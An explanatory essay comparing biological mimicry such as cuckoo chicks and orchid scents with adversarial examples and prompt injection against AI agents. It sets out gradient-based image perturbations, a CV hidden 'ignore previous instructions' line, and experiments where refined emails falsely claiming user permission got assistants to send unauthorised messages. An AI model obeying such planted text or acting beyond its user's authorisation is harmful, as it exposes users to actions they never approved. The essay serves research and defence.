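# Can any evolved or trained perceptual system escape exploitation by adversaries?

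## What it means to escape exploitation

Anyone who controls what an animal or AI system perceives can steer its actions. Biologists study this problem as mimicry and parasitism. Computer scientists study it as adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. Whether any perceiver, evolved or trained, can escape exploitation depends a good deal on what "exploitation" and "escape" mean, and two well-studied cases help to clarify both terms.

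The common cuckoo has other birds raise its young. A female flies to the nest of a small bird such as a reed warbler, removes one egg and lays one of her own, all in under ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, still naked and blind, pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, while it grows to as much as six times their own weight. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes experiments on why the warblers bring it so much food. Warblers brought less food to a single blackbird or song thrush chick than to a cuckoo chick of the same weight, so size alone does not explain it. When the experimenters played cuckoo begging calls through a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they would feed a cuckoo. A recording of a whole brood of reed warblers,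 which together call about as fast as one cuckoo chick, had the same effect.

The machine case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into categories. They shifted each number encoding a photograph by 0.007, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A person cannot see the difference, but it changed GoogLeNet's label for the photograph.

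The warbler and GoogLeNet are both receivers, meaning they perceive something and act on it. The cuckoo chick is a mimic, and the brood it sounds like is the original. (Biologists call the original the "model", which could be confused with an AI model.) The altered photograph is also a mimic, and its original is the category of things that normally get the label it received.

A mimic's resemblance only has to be good enough to fool the receiver, according to the current view as described in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*. *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* warns that tests of mimicry mislead when they leave out the receiver's perception. People would misjudge both the cuckoo chick and the altered photograph, because to them the chick looks nothing like a young warbler and the photograph looks identical to the original.

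### How a classifier goes wrong

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and combines it with a large set of internal numbers, called weights, to produce a label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its errors on labelled examples, from deployment, in which the finished model labels new inputs.

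Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label. Training sets the labels at scattered points, and nobody chooses where the borders run in between. An adversarial example is an input that someone has moved, usually slightly, across a border it should not have crossed.

"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, define the matter this way: a point x of class c has an ε-adversarial example if there is some point x̂ with

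C(x̂) ≠ c and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε,

where C is the classifier and d is a measure of distance. The choice of d matters. The max norm limits how far any single pixel value may move, the Euclidean norm limits the overall size of the change, and a third common measure counts how many pixels changed at all. A claim that a classifier is robust means little until it comes with both a distance and an ε.

Why should an invisible change do so much? Goodfellow and colleagues start from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the input x, the score becomes

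w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Under the max norm, the attacker raises the score most by shifting every input by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then adds to the score, so with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only a tiny amount.

With 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007 (made-up but reasonable figures), the aligned perturbation moves the score by 10.5. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each shift by coin toss, the shifts mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. The shifts are the same size in both cases, so the harm comes from their direction.

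A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, so the attacker needs another way to learn which direction to push each pixel. The gradient supplies it. Training relies on a cost J, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and a standard algorithm can calculate how J would respond to a small change in each input. An attacker who wants the network to be more wrong sets

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

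meaning that every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the cost. One pass of calculation is enough. For a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method finds the worst possible perturbation exactly, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget there was larger, a quarter of the range from blank to ink, though people could still read the digits.

### Agents and prompt injection

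An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that reads outside material and takes actions through tools such as email or a browser. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in that material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that instructs the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal mechanism for separating an instruction from a document that contains one. Here the hidden line is the mimic, and a genuine instruction is the original.

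This attacker has no ε limit and can write anything, as long as the user does not notice. That condition is easy to meet. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and found that about 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays.

### Four claims that come apart

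"This system can be fooled" may mean any of the following:

1. An input exists that fools the receiver.
2. An adversary can find that input.
3. The adversary profits enough to persist.
4. The loss to the receiver is large.

Arguments about robustness often slide from the first claim to the last as though each one brought the next along with it. None does.

A weakness can exist without being discovered. The formal definition above requires only that a bad point lie within reach. Shafahi and colleagues prove that, for certain classes of problem, most inputs must have such a point whatever the classifier. But an attacker still has to find it, and the coin-toss arithmetic suggests that blind search can do poorly. Birds have undiscovered weaknesses too. Davies recounts how it took experimenters to make a model egg, slightly larger and more finely speckled than a real one, that herring gulls preferred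 to their own.

Adversaries often find a way to fool a perceptual system without being able to profit from it. Small birds that nest in holes or raise their young on seeds seldom reject odd eggs, so a cuckoo would hardly need a disguise to fool them, but a laying cuckoo cannot get into the hole and a young cuckoo cannot live on seeds. A trick may also be profitable with one receiver but not with another. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that exaggerated calls, which should bring more food, brought less from an uncommon host. The input that fooled GoogLeNet was easy to find, but nobody profited from it.

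Prompt injection looked much like this until recently. In April 2026 Google reported that a search for known injection patterns in a public archive of the web had found mostly pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to favour one business over another, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, even though researchers had already published better methods. Google's explanation was that attackers weigh effort and expense against the likely gain, and that hijacked AI systems had often been too unreliable to carry out a malicious task. The search probably undercounts, because it could miss unfamiliar wording and left out most social media. The balance is also shifting. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and in August Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were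 developing tools for such attacks. The third claim, unlike the first, can become true of a system that has not changed.

A profitable fraud can cause a large loss to one victim but a small average loss across all potential victims. A pair of reed warblers with a cuckoo in the nest loses the entire brood. Across Britain, cuckoos parasitise only about 6% of reed warbler nests, although the figure has ranged from 2% to 22% at one closely watched site. A rate of 6% is enough to sustain the cuckoos, yet the average loss per nest is small. Similarly, a web page that gets shopping assistants to recommend its owner's products could bring the owner a steady income while leaving each customer with a slightly worse purchase.

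The fourth claim can also hold without the third. Google's finds included hidden commands that would delete every file on a user's machine. Google thought them unlikely to work, but if one had worked, the user would have lost a great deal and the command's author would have gained nothing. That would be damage without exploitation, if exploitation means a response that harms the receiver and benefits an adversary often enough for the adversary to persist. Such one-off damage matters to a computer's owner, even though a warbler lineage can mostly ignore it.

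### Three strengths of escape

The most demanding kind of escape is to make no errors. A receiver can err by accepting a fake (a miss) or by rejecting something genuine (a false alarm). Both must count as errors, because otherwise a bird could escape exploitation by cuckoos simply by throwing out every egg, including its own. A classifier makes no errors if it labels every genuine input correctly and keeps that label for every change within the perturbation budget.

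Most people would settle for a weaker kind of escape, a low rate of successful fraud. That rate is easy to misread because it combines how often adversaries try with how often their attempts succeed. Reed warblers accept 81% of real cuckoo eggs, so fraud is uncommon among them mainly because cuckoos are uncommon. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly one for every 100,000 addresses searched. In their tests, models obeyed at most 8% of the time, with smaller models reading plain text doing worst. An agent opening pages at random would therefore almost never be exploited. But if an adversary picks the page, the rarity of planted instructions doesn't protect the agent, and how much the low rate of obedience protects it depends on how hard the adversary has worked on the wording.

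The third kind is bounded harm, in which the receiver may be fooled often, or every time, but the harm from each failure is limited. Reed warblers have no such limit within a nest, since they lose everything in it if they accept one cuckoo egg. For an AI agent, the limit depends on its tools. David C advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection lets the attacker do whatever those tools can do. A model that can send email therefore exposes its user to far more harm than one that can only write summaries, which exposes the user only to a bad summary.

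There are two broad responses to the threat, robust perception and containment. Robust perception makes the receiver better at telling mimics from originals, with the aim of eliminating errors or keeping the rate of fraud low. Host birds have made some progress toward this. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) reviews evidence that hosts can improve their decisions by combining an egg's appearance with other cues, such as an adult cuckoo near the nest or the number of eggs already laid. Containment leaves perception as it is and limits what the receiver can do, so that fooling it causes bounded harm. The two are compatible, and David C recommends both measures that make injection less likely to succeed and fixed rules outside the model that constrain its actions.

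### Rehearsal

The comparison between birds and software is weak in one respect, because a software attacker can practise far more than a cuckoo can. A female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season, and each is a single attempt on a particular nest. A rejected egg affects the egg colour of later cuckoos only by leaving its mother with fewer descendants. An attacker who has a copy of a classifier can try a million perturbations overnight, following the gradient at each step, and release only the one that works, so the failures never reach the target.

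NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query it. Even a black-box attacker can often develop attacks on a substitute model, because adversarial examples that fool one model tend to fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this with two networks that read handwritten digits, one of them trained to resist such attacks. Examples built against the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time, and examples built against the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

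Rehearsing on the live target is riskier for the attacker. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an injection, and that failed calls to an agent's tools can reveal those attempts to an operator who keeps logs.

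## Forgeries that leave no evidence

An indistinguishable forgery is a fake that gives the receiver exactly the evidence the genuine article would give. Whether a fake qualifies depends on what the receiver can check. A forged banknote may fool a shopper but fail under a bank's ultraviolet lamp. The cuckoo chick and the altered photograph don't qualify, because both gave the receiver evidence that could have corrected it. The chick grows to several times the size of its foster parents, and the photograph still shows its original subject. Some cuckoo eggs come much closer to being indistinguishable. Better perception doesn't help against an indistinguishable forgery, as a short proof shows.

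### A limit on every rule

Suppose a receiver gets one observation, x, from a case that is equally likely to be genuine or fake. Genuine cases produce x with probability P(x), and fakes produce it with probability Q(x). If the receiver accepts on seeing x, it is wrong whenever the case was a fake, which adds ½Q(x) to its overall error rate. If it rejects, it adds ½P(x). The best it can do is pick the smaller of the two, and tossing a coin only gives an average of them. Adding up over all possible observations,

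error ≥ ½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x)).

The sum measures how far the two distributions overlap. Statisticians usually express the same thing through the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no observation could come from both. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half their difference. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the overlap is 1 − TV, and so

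error ≥ (1 − TV(P, Q))/2.

A receiver that accepts whenever P(x) is at least as large as Q(x) reaches this limit exactly. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) give the general proof, which uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma and also covers continuous measurements.

A collector is offered an old coin that has an even chance of being forged, and can judge it only by whether it carries a certain mark. If every genuine coin has the mark and no forgery does, TV is 1 and the collector need never be wrong. If 75% of genuine coins and 25% of forgeries have it, TV is 0.5, and the best rule is to accept marked coins and reject unmarked ones, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If forgeries have the mark as often as genuine coins do, TV is 0 and any rule is wrong half the time.

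A TV of 0.5 can also arise when half the forgeries are perfect and the other half are obvious. The collector is again wrong a quarter of the time, but now every error is a missed forgery. This case is unstable because the forger chooses Q. A forger who learns which coins get through can make only those, and TV then falls to 0.

### Unequal odds and unequal costs

Fakes seldom make up half of all cases, and the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Let f be the fraction of cases that are fake, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The receiver should then accept when

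P(x)/Q(x) ≥ f·M / ((1 − f)·A).

Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives this threshold and shows that the lowest achievable loss can still be calculated from the total variation distance between the two distributions, after scaling each by its frequency and the loss from misclassifying it.

With an indistinguishable forgery, P(x)/Q(x) is 1 for every x. The observation then has no effect on the decision, so the receiver should either accept everything or reject everything. Suppose 1% of cases are fake and a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit. If a miss causes a loss of 50 units, the average loss per case is 0.5 units for accepting everything and 0.99 for rejecting everything, so the receiver should accept. If a miss causes a loss of 200 units, the average loss from accepting everything rises to 2 units,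 so the receiver should reject. The two policies are equally good when the loss from a miss is 99 times the loss from a false alarm.

The receiver that accepts everything is wrong in only 1% of these cases, even though it cannot tell a fake from the real thing.

### What new evidence can do

The limit holds for a reed warbler, a neural network and any future system, because the proof makes no assumption about how the receiver decides. More intelligence can help a receiver reach the limit but not exceed it. To exceed it, the receiver has to observe something else.

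Work on detecting AI-written text illustrates both points. It measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that no detector can have an AUROC above

½ + TV − TV²/2,

and reports that the estimated TV between human and AI text fell as language models improved. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) counters that a detector will often have many pieces of text from the same account. If the pieces are independent, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as they grow.

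The coin collector can use the same trick if a dealer's coins all come from one source. With the 75% and 25% figures, using the majority result from three coins cuts the error rate from 25% to about 16%, and using nine coins cuts it to about 5%. But this works only if a single coin carries some information. If TV is 0 for one coin, it is 0 for nine, and the collector needs another kind of evidence, such as a record of where the coins were found.

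### Prompt injection as false context

Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data, so that an agent obeys its user and treats everything else it reads as information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that these defences miss a large class of attacks. An email can get an agent to act without giving it an order, by describing a situation in which acting would be the right thing to do.

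They analyse these attacks with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe a flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian illustrate how each can go wrong when an AI agent books a holiday with another company's agent:

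| Parameter | What it specifies | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who the information or request comes from | The other agent cites an insurer that may not exist |
| Recipient | Who receives it | A deposit goes to an undisclosed third company |
| Subject | Whom it concerns | The booking commits a spouse who never agreed |
| Information type | What kind of thing it is | A non-refundable deposit passes for a non-binding hold |
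| Transmission principle | The conditions that make the flow acceptable | The other agent cites a local rule that nobody can confirm |

The same analysis extends to actions such as sending an email. An attacker can supply a false parameter value that would make the action appropriate if the value were true. An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and manipulate the agent's judgement of what the user would want. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming helps the user if this claim is true, but the same sentence is an attack if it is false.

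A policy for handling such claims will accept some false ones or reject some true ones. The November 2026 revision of the paper makes this precise with two states of the world in which the agent observes exactly the same thing, including its memory and the results of any checks. The action is appropriate in the first state but inappropriate in the second, where an attacker has produced the same appearance. If the agent acts on that observation with probability p, it wrongly acts in the attack state with probability p and wrongly refuses in the genuine state with probability 1 − p. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. An agent that always does the same thing on the same evidence gets one of the two states wrong every time.

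This is the TV = 0 case for a single pair of situations. The theorem covers the probabilities of error within the pair, but not how often each situation arises or how much harm each error does. An agent that refuses every such request never falls for the attack, and the inconvenience may be small if the user only has to send the email personally.

### The email experiments

To test agents on such attacks, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built a set of paired emails. In one pair, a finance officer writes to Alex about an expense report due that day. In the attack version, Alex has asked the assistant only for a summary, and the email contains a false claim that a standing procedure already authorises the assistant to send confirmations. The assistant should only summarise the email. In the benign version, Alex has asked the assistant to send confirmations when a deadline falls that day, and the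 officer merely invites a reply, so the assistant should send one. The two emails match closely in length, tone and topic, and both mention the assistant, so an agent can't identify the attack from that word alone.

Classifiers meant to detect prompt injection did about as well as guessing on these emails, with AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.59. This is weak evidence that the emails are indistinguishable. The AUROC formula limits the best possible detector, so a poor score from one detector does not set an upper limit on TV. Detectors of this type are also built for a narrow task. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's model card for one such family, the detectors flag text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The larger of the family's two models has an AUROC of 0.998 on English attempts to override a model's safeguards, but the paired emails contain no such attempts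 because their makers ruled them out. Meta tried a broader category in an earlier version and dropped it as too broad to be useful.

A receiver that also reads the user's request can easily tell the pairs apart, since Alex authorised replies in one case and not in the other. An assistant that sent email only when its user had asked it to would get both versions right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this in the attack scenarios, sending an email in only one of 150. In one published example, it correctly noted that the claim of permission came from a third party and that the user had said no such thing.

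Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that current safety training may reduce both usefulness and security, which on this test would mean sending fewer of the replies the user wanted and more of those the user did not. One possible reason is that such training gives a model practice at ignoring planted commands but none at judging whether a claim of permission is true. In *Meta-SecAlign*, for example, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) train a model on requests such as one for an omelette recipe, with an unrelated question about the origins of yoga planted in the accompanying data, and reward it for ignoring the question. They assume that the agent knows which inputs to trust and that outside material never contains legitimate instructions.

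Some of the usefulness lost to safety training has causes other than indistinguishable forgeries. When Chen and colleagues always put the planted question at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it came from the user. Its success rate on a set of agent tasks was 15.5%, down from 59.8% before any safety training. When they put about half of the planted questions at the beginning instead, the rate rose to 84.5%. The first model had been rejecting genuine requests because it relied on a bad cue. Better training could not have fixed this if genuine and planted requests had looked the same to the model.

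Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let an attacker adapt. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attack emails, with access to the assistant's standing instructions and feedback after each failure. It had up to 45 attempts at each of the 150 scenarios, in three separate runs of 15. It succeeded in 145 of them, or 96.7%, and its first email worked 61.4% of the time. The best emails also fooled other models without further adjustment:

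| Assistant | Original attack emails | Emails refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

The jump from 0.67% to 96.7% is good evidence that a test with fixed attacks can badly overstate an agent's security. It is weaker evidence for the impossibility argument. The refined emails most often misrepresented what the user had said earlier, which checking the user's sent mail would expose in an ordinary office. The experimenters gave the assistant no such check, and told it to send without asking the user whenever sending seemed appropriate. But the user had asked only for a summary, so the same simple rule, to send only on the user's own request, would have stopped all these attacks. The rule would inconvenience users who had given a standing permission elsewhere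 and expected the assistant to find it. Newer models may well do better on the same emails, which would be impossible if the forged and genuine versions were truly indistinguishable.

In a variant of the experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to rely on persuasion alone, without inventing any permission. The attacker rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. They treat that figure as only a rough indication because the attacker sometimes invented permission anyway.

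Two further experiments, without an attacker, show how much extra evidence helps. In the first, a user let an agent handle one kind of request, and then a different kind arrived. Without any history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the out-of-scope request 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the agents had seen one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

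In the second experiment, an email thread combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. The missing evidence was one sentence, which the user could supply with almost no effort. Once the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

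### How often is a request uncheckable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. They also prove that the trade-off persists however much the agent can verify, but only by assuming that at least one such pair remains at every level of verification. The "always" in their title depends on this assumption, which they support with an informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts while each method of checking covers only some of them.

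Many requests do leave something for outside material to decide. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 test tasks for agents that shop, work on software projects and handle everyday chores. Unlike earlier tests, theirs included helpful instructions from third parties. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts these tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user leaves open what action to take in 12 tasks and some detail of the action in 30, and fully specifies the other 18. That makes 70% open in some respect, but the share among real requests could be much lower because Li and Wen set out to write open-ended tasks.

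An agent can sometimes check an open request. In one task that Chen and colleagues use, an agent reads a file of landlord's notices and adjusts the rent payment accordingly. The agent cannot treat a notice as inert data, because the notice has to determine what the agent does. But the agent might compare the new rent with the lease, refuse to pay into an unfamiliar account, or telephone the landlord. A forged notice would have to pass every check the agent actually makes.

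Claims about what the user has authorised are probably the easiest to check, because the user can confirm or deny them. Software can also do this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol in which a user's authorisation is a digitally signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. An email with only a written claim of permission would lack the signature. But a signature cannot establish that a client is really waiting, even if the person who signed the message is who they appear to be.

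*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) considers tasks in which untrusted data has to drive the agent's action, such as reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. Defences that isolate untrusted data have trouble with these tasks. The agent can ask the user for approval each time, but users grow tired of the questions, and an attacker can try to fool the user instead. According to the paper, the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured.

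The hardest requests are those that an agent cannot check before it has to act. An attacker can send only these, but how much an agent loses by refusing them depends on how common they are in ordinary traffic. If few genuine requests are both urgent and uncheckable, the agent can refuse them all, or leave them to its user, and lose little, but if they make up much of what people want agents for, every policy has serious drawbacks.

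## Misleading cues and the hidden preferences of recognition systems

Many fakes succeed despite leaving plenty of evidence. A misleading cue is a feature that triggers a response even though other evidence available to the receiver would show that the response is wrong. A better perceiver with the same senses could therefore avoid being fooled by a misleading cue, but not by an indistinguishable forgery. A receiver that falls for a misleading cue has an error rate above the minimum of (1 − TV)/2, so a better rule applied to the same evidence would make fewer errors, though it may not be worth the resources it requires.

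### Bottles, blue cloth and orchids

The biologists Gwynne and Rentz found male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts how they then placed four bottles on open ground. Beetles found two of them within half an hour, and six males in all climbed on. None left until the biologists removed it, and another male held on to his bottle while ants bit his genitals. Females of the species are larger than males and cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel Beetles' Misplaced Affection Has Deadly Consequences*, so a flying male probably does well to investigate large objects on the ground. But a male clinging to a bottle can presumably feel that it is hard glass and has no legs, so a beetle that made better use of the same senses would leave. The bottle is a misleading cue, but nobody is exploiting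 the beetle, since the brewer gains nothing from its mistake.

People exploit a similar mistake in flies. Tsetse, horse flies and most other day-active biting flies are attracted to blue objects, so disease-control programmes kill them with blue traps and insecticide-treated cloth. In *Why are biting flies attracted to blue objects?*, Santer, Akanyeti and colleagues (2023) tested whether blue cloth looks to a fly like an animal or like a patch of shade. They calculated how a fly's five main types of light receptor would respond to 72 leaves and 72 samples of fur and feathers, then trained small neural networks to tell animals from leaves using only those five responses. The networks were right 84.7% of the time on samples held back from training. The researchers then gave 20 of the networks the calculated responses to 11 blue, black and violet fabrics used in fly control. In open light, at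 least 15 of the 20 networks classified each fabric as an animal. Separate networks trained to recognise shade never classified the fabrics as shade in open light.

The animal networks worked mainly by comparing blue with green. More blue pushed them towards "animal" and more green towards "leaf", which is a sensible way to tell fur from foliage. Blue cloth reflects a lot of blue and very little green, so the networks confidently misclassify it as "animal". Fur reflects more light at longer wavelengths, and therefore more green than blue, so the five receptors probably carry enough information to separate it from cloth. But the networks had not been trained on blue cloth and had only two labels, "animal" and "leaf". Flies seldom encounter blue objects in nature either. Santer and colleagues expect real flies to need smell as well to find a host, because bark and soil have much the same colours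 as fur.

Biologists use the term supernormal stimuli for fakes that work better than the real thing. The best-known examples are eggs, such as the speckled model egg that herring gulls preferred to their own. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) describes another example from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, in which an oystercatcher offered three eggs favoured an oversized one over one of natural size.

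Male bees of the species *Colletes cunicularius* pollinate the orchid *Ophrys exaltata* while trying to mate with its flowers. According to the news report *European orchids*, the ecologists Nicolas Vereecken and Florian Schiestl found that males preferred the orchid's scent to the female bee's. The two scents were similar but not identical, although the researchers had expected an exact copy.

If a receiver prefers the fake, the fake must be distinguishable from the real thing. Otherwise the receiver would respond to both equally often. Suppose a male responds to 70% of orchid scents and 30% of female scents (made-up figures). The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of scent must then be at least 0.4, and a male that did the opposite would be wrong only 30% of the time. The male's antennae therefore pick up information that could help him avoid the orchid, but he responds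 to it in the wrong direction.

The cuckoo's begging call is a misleading cue too, since the warblers can see that the brood they hear is a single enormous chick.

Many of these responses are useful in the setting where they evolved. A sensory trap is a signal that triggers a response that evolved for another purpose. Female fiddler crabs of the species *Uca beebei* face a high risk from predators when they cross open ground, and they head for upright objects to hide behind. Some males build mud pillars beside their burrows, which bring them more visits from passing females. The pillar also gives the female some shelter while she inspects the male, so a sensory trap need not harm the receiver.

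### Arak and Enquist's argument

Natural selection could in principle remove each of these errors once it reduced fitness enough, but Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist argued in *Hidden preferences and the evolution of signals* (1993) that others would always remain. A hidden preference is a tendency to respond more strongly to a signal that nobody has yet sent than to the signals the receiver evolved with.

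Their argument starts from the premise that many different mechanisms recognise the familiar signal equally well. Suppose a signal has two features, and the familiar signal has a value of 1 for each. A receiver's response is a weighted sum of the two, as in the simple classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed. Here are three such receivers:

| Weights | No signal (0, 0) | Familiar signal (1, 1) | First feature doubled (2, 1) | Second feature doubled (1, 2) |
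|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All three distinguish the familiar signal from silence equally well, so selection for that ability doesn't favour one over another. They differ only in how they respond to signals that don't yet exist, and each responds more strongly to at least one of those than to the familiar signal.

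Phelps and Ryan (2000), in *History influences signal recognition*, tested this premise against a real animal, the túngara frog. Males attract females with a whine, to which they may add short notes called chucks. Phelps and Ryan put neural networks through different evolutionary histories and then required them to recognise this call. All the histories produced networks that could do it, but the networks responded differently to unfamiliar sounds. The networks that best predicted real females' responses were those whose history was closest to the one biologists had inferred for the frog. This is good support for the premise, and it means that hidden preferences can be partly predicted from a species' past.

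The other premise is that signals vary in many dimensions. Enquist and colleagues note that an animal with 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, could receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, while estimates of the human brain's storage capacity range from 2³³ to 2⁵² bits. Animals cannot store a separate response for every pattern, so they have to treat new patterns like similar ones they already know. Selection has acted only on responses to patterns that actually occurred.

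Arak and Enquist conclude that some novel signal will excite the receiver more than any it evolved with. For that to be false, there would have to be a familiar signal that every possible change made less exciting to the receiver. This is easy to imagine when signals vary along one dimension, but harder with a thousand, because the receiver's response must weaken in both directions along every dimension, including those along which the familiar signal has never varied.

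This argument rests on plausibility, although later theorems give geometric proofs for certain classifiers. It also claims less than it may seem to, since Enquist and colleagues note that animals usually respond less to an altered stimulus than to the familiar one. The exceptions occur mostly when the alteration makes the stimulus more intense or when the animal has had to learn a distinction. For example, a pigeon that gets food for pecking at one colour but not at a neighbouring colour may peck most at a third, further from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift. A random change will therefore usually make a signal less effective, so a signaller has to find one of the exceptions.

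Exaggerating a signal can also stop making it more effective. Female túngara frogs have a limited ability to notice further elaboration in an already elaborate call, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Females Can Place Limits on Evolution of Attractive Features in Males* (2011). The females' response, rather than the danger from bats that hunt by the call, limits the evolution of more complex calls.

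### Small networks and their critics

Enquist and Arak supported the argument with simulations in a companion paper in *Nature*, also from 1993. They used a neural network to represent a female bird. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* explains that the network received a picture of a male with a certain tail length, and the strength of its output represented her response. Enquist and Arak trained it by making random changes to its weights and keeping those that improved recognition, as in natural selection. The resulting networks could respond more strongly to exaggerated tails than to the ones they had evolved to recognise. Because the training had not selected for a preference for long tails, Enquist and Arak suggested that such preferences are a by-product of recognition.

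In 1994 they proposed that the same process also explains why so many animal signals are symmetrical. The network in this study had a square retina of 49 cells, each with one red, one green and one blue receptor. The 147 receptors fed 15 artificial neurons, which fed one more that gave a yes-or-no output. The network had to tell a small coloured pattern from a white one, a black one and a random one, whatever the pattern's position or orientation on the retina. The network and the pattern evolved in turn, and the patterns became brightly coloured and symmetrical.

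Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected that networks this simple may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, and so cannot establish general principles of perception. They argued against the proponents' claim that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely parallels peak shift or supernormal stimuli. They also suspected that the preference for symmetry came from how the model was set up.

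Bullock and Cliff's *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals* shows that the preference for symmetry in Enquist and Arak's model was really a preference for homogeneity. Bullock and Cliff rebuilt the model and got symmetrical patterns too. But Enquist and Arak had shown each pattern in only four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. A pattern with four matching quarters looks the same in all four, which makes it easy to recognise. Real animals can appear at any angle. When Bullock and Cliff used 16 orientations instead, the patterns evolved towards a single uniform colour, which is symmetrical only because it has no structure. Complex symmetrical patterns did not persist even when the simulation started with them.

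This result weakens the explanation of symmetry much more than the general argument, because the networks still had preferences that nobody had built in. They favoured bold colours, and the particular colour a pattern ended up with depended partly on the network's random starting weights. But the signaller and the receiver in this model both benefit when recognition succeeds, so the model has no bearing on exploitation.

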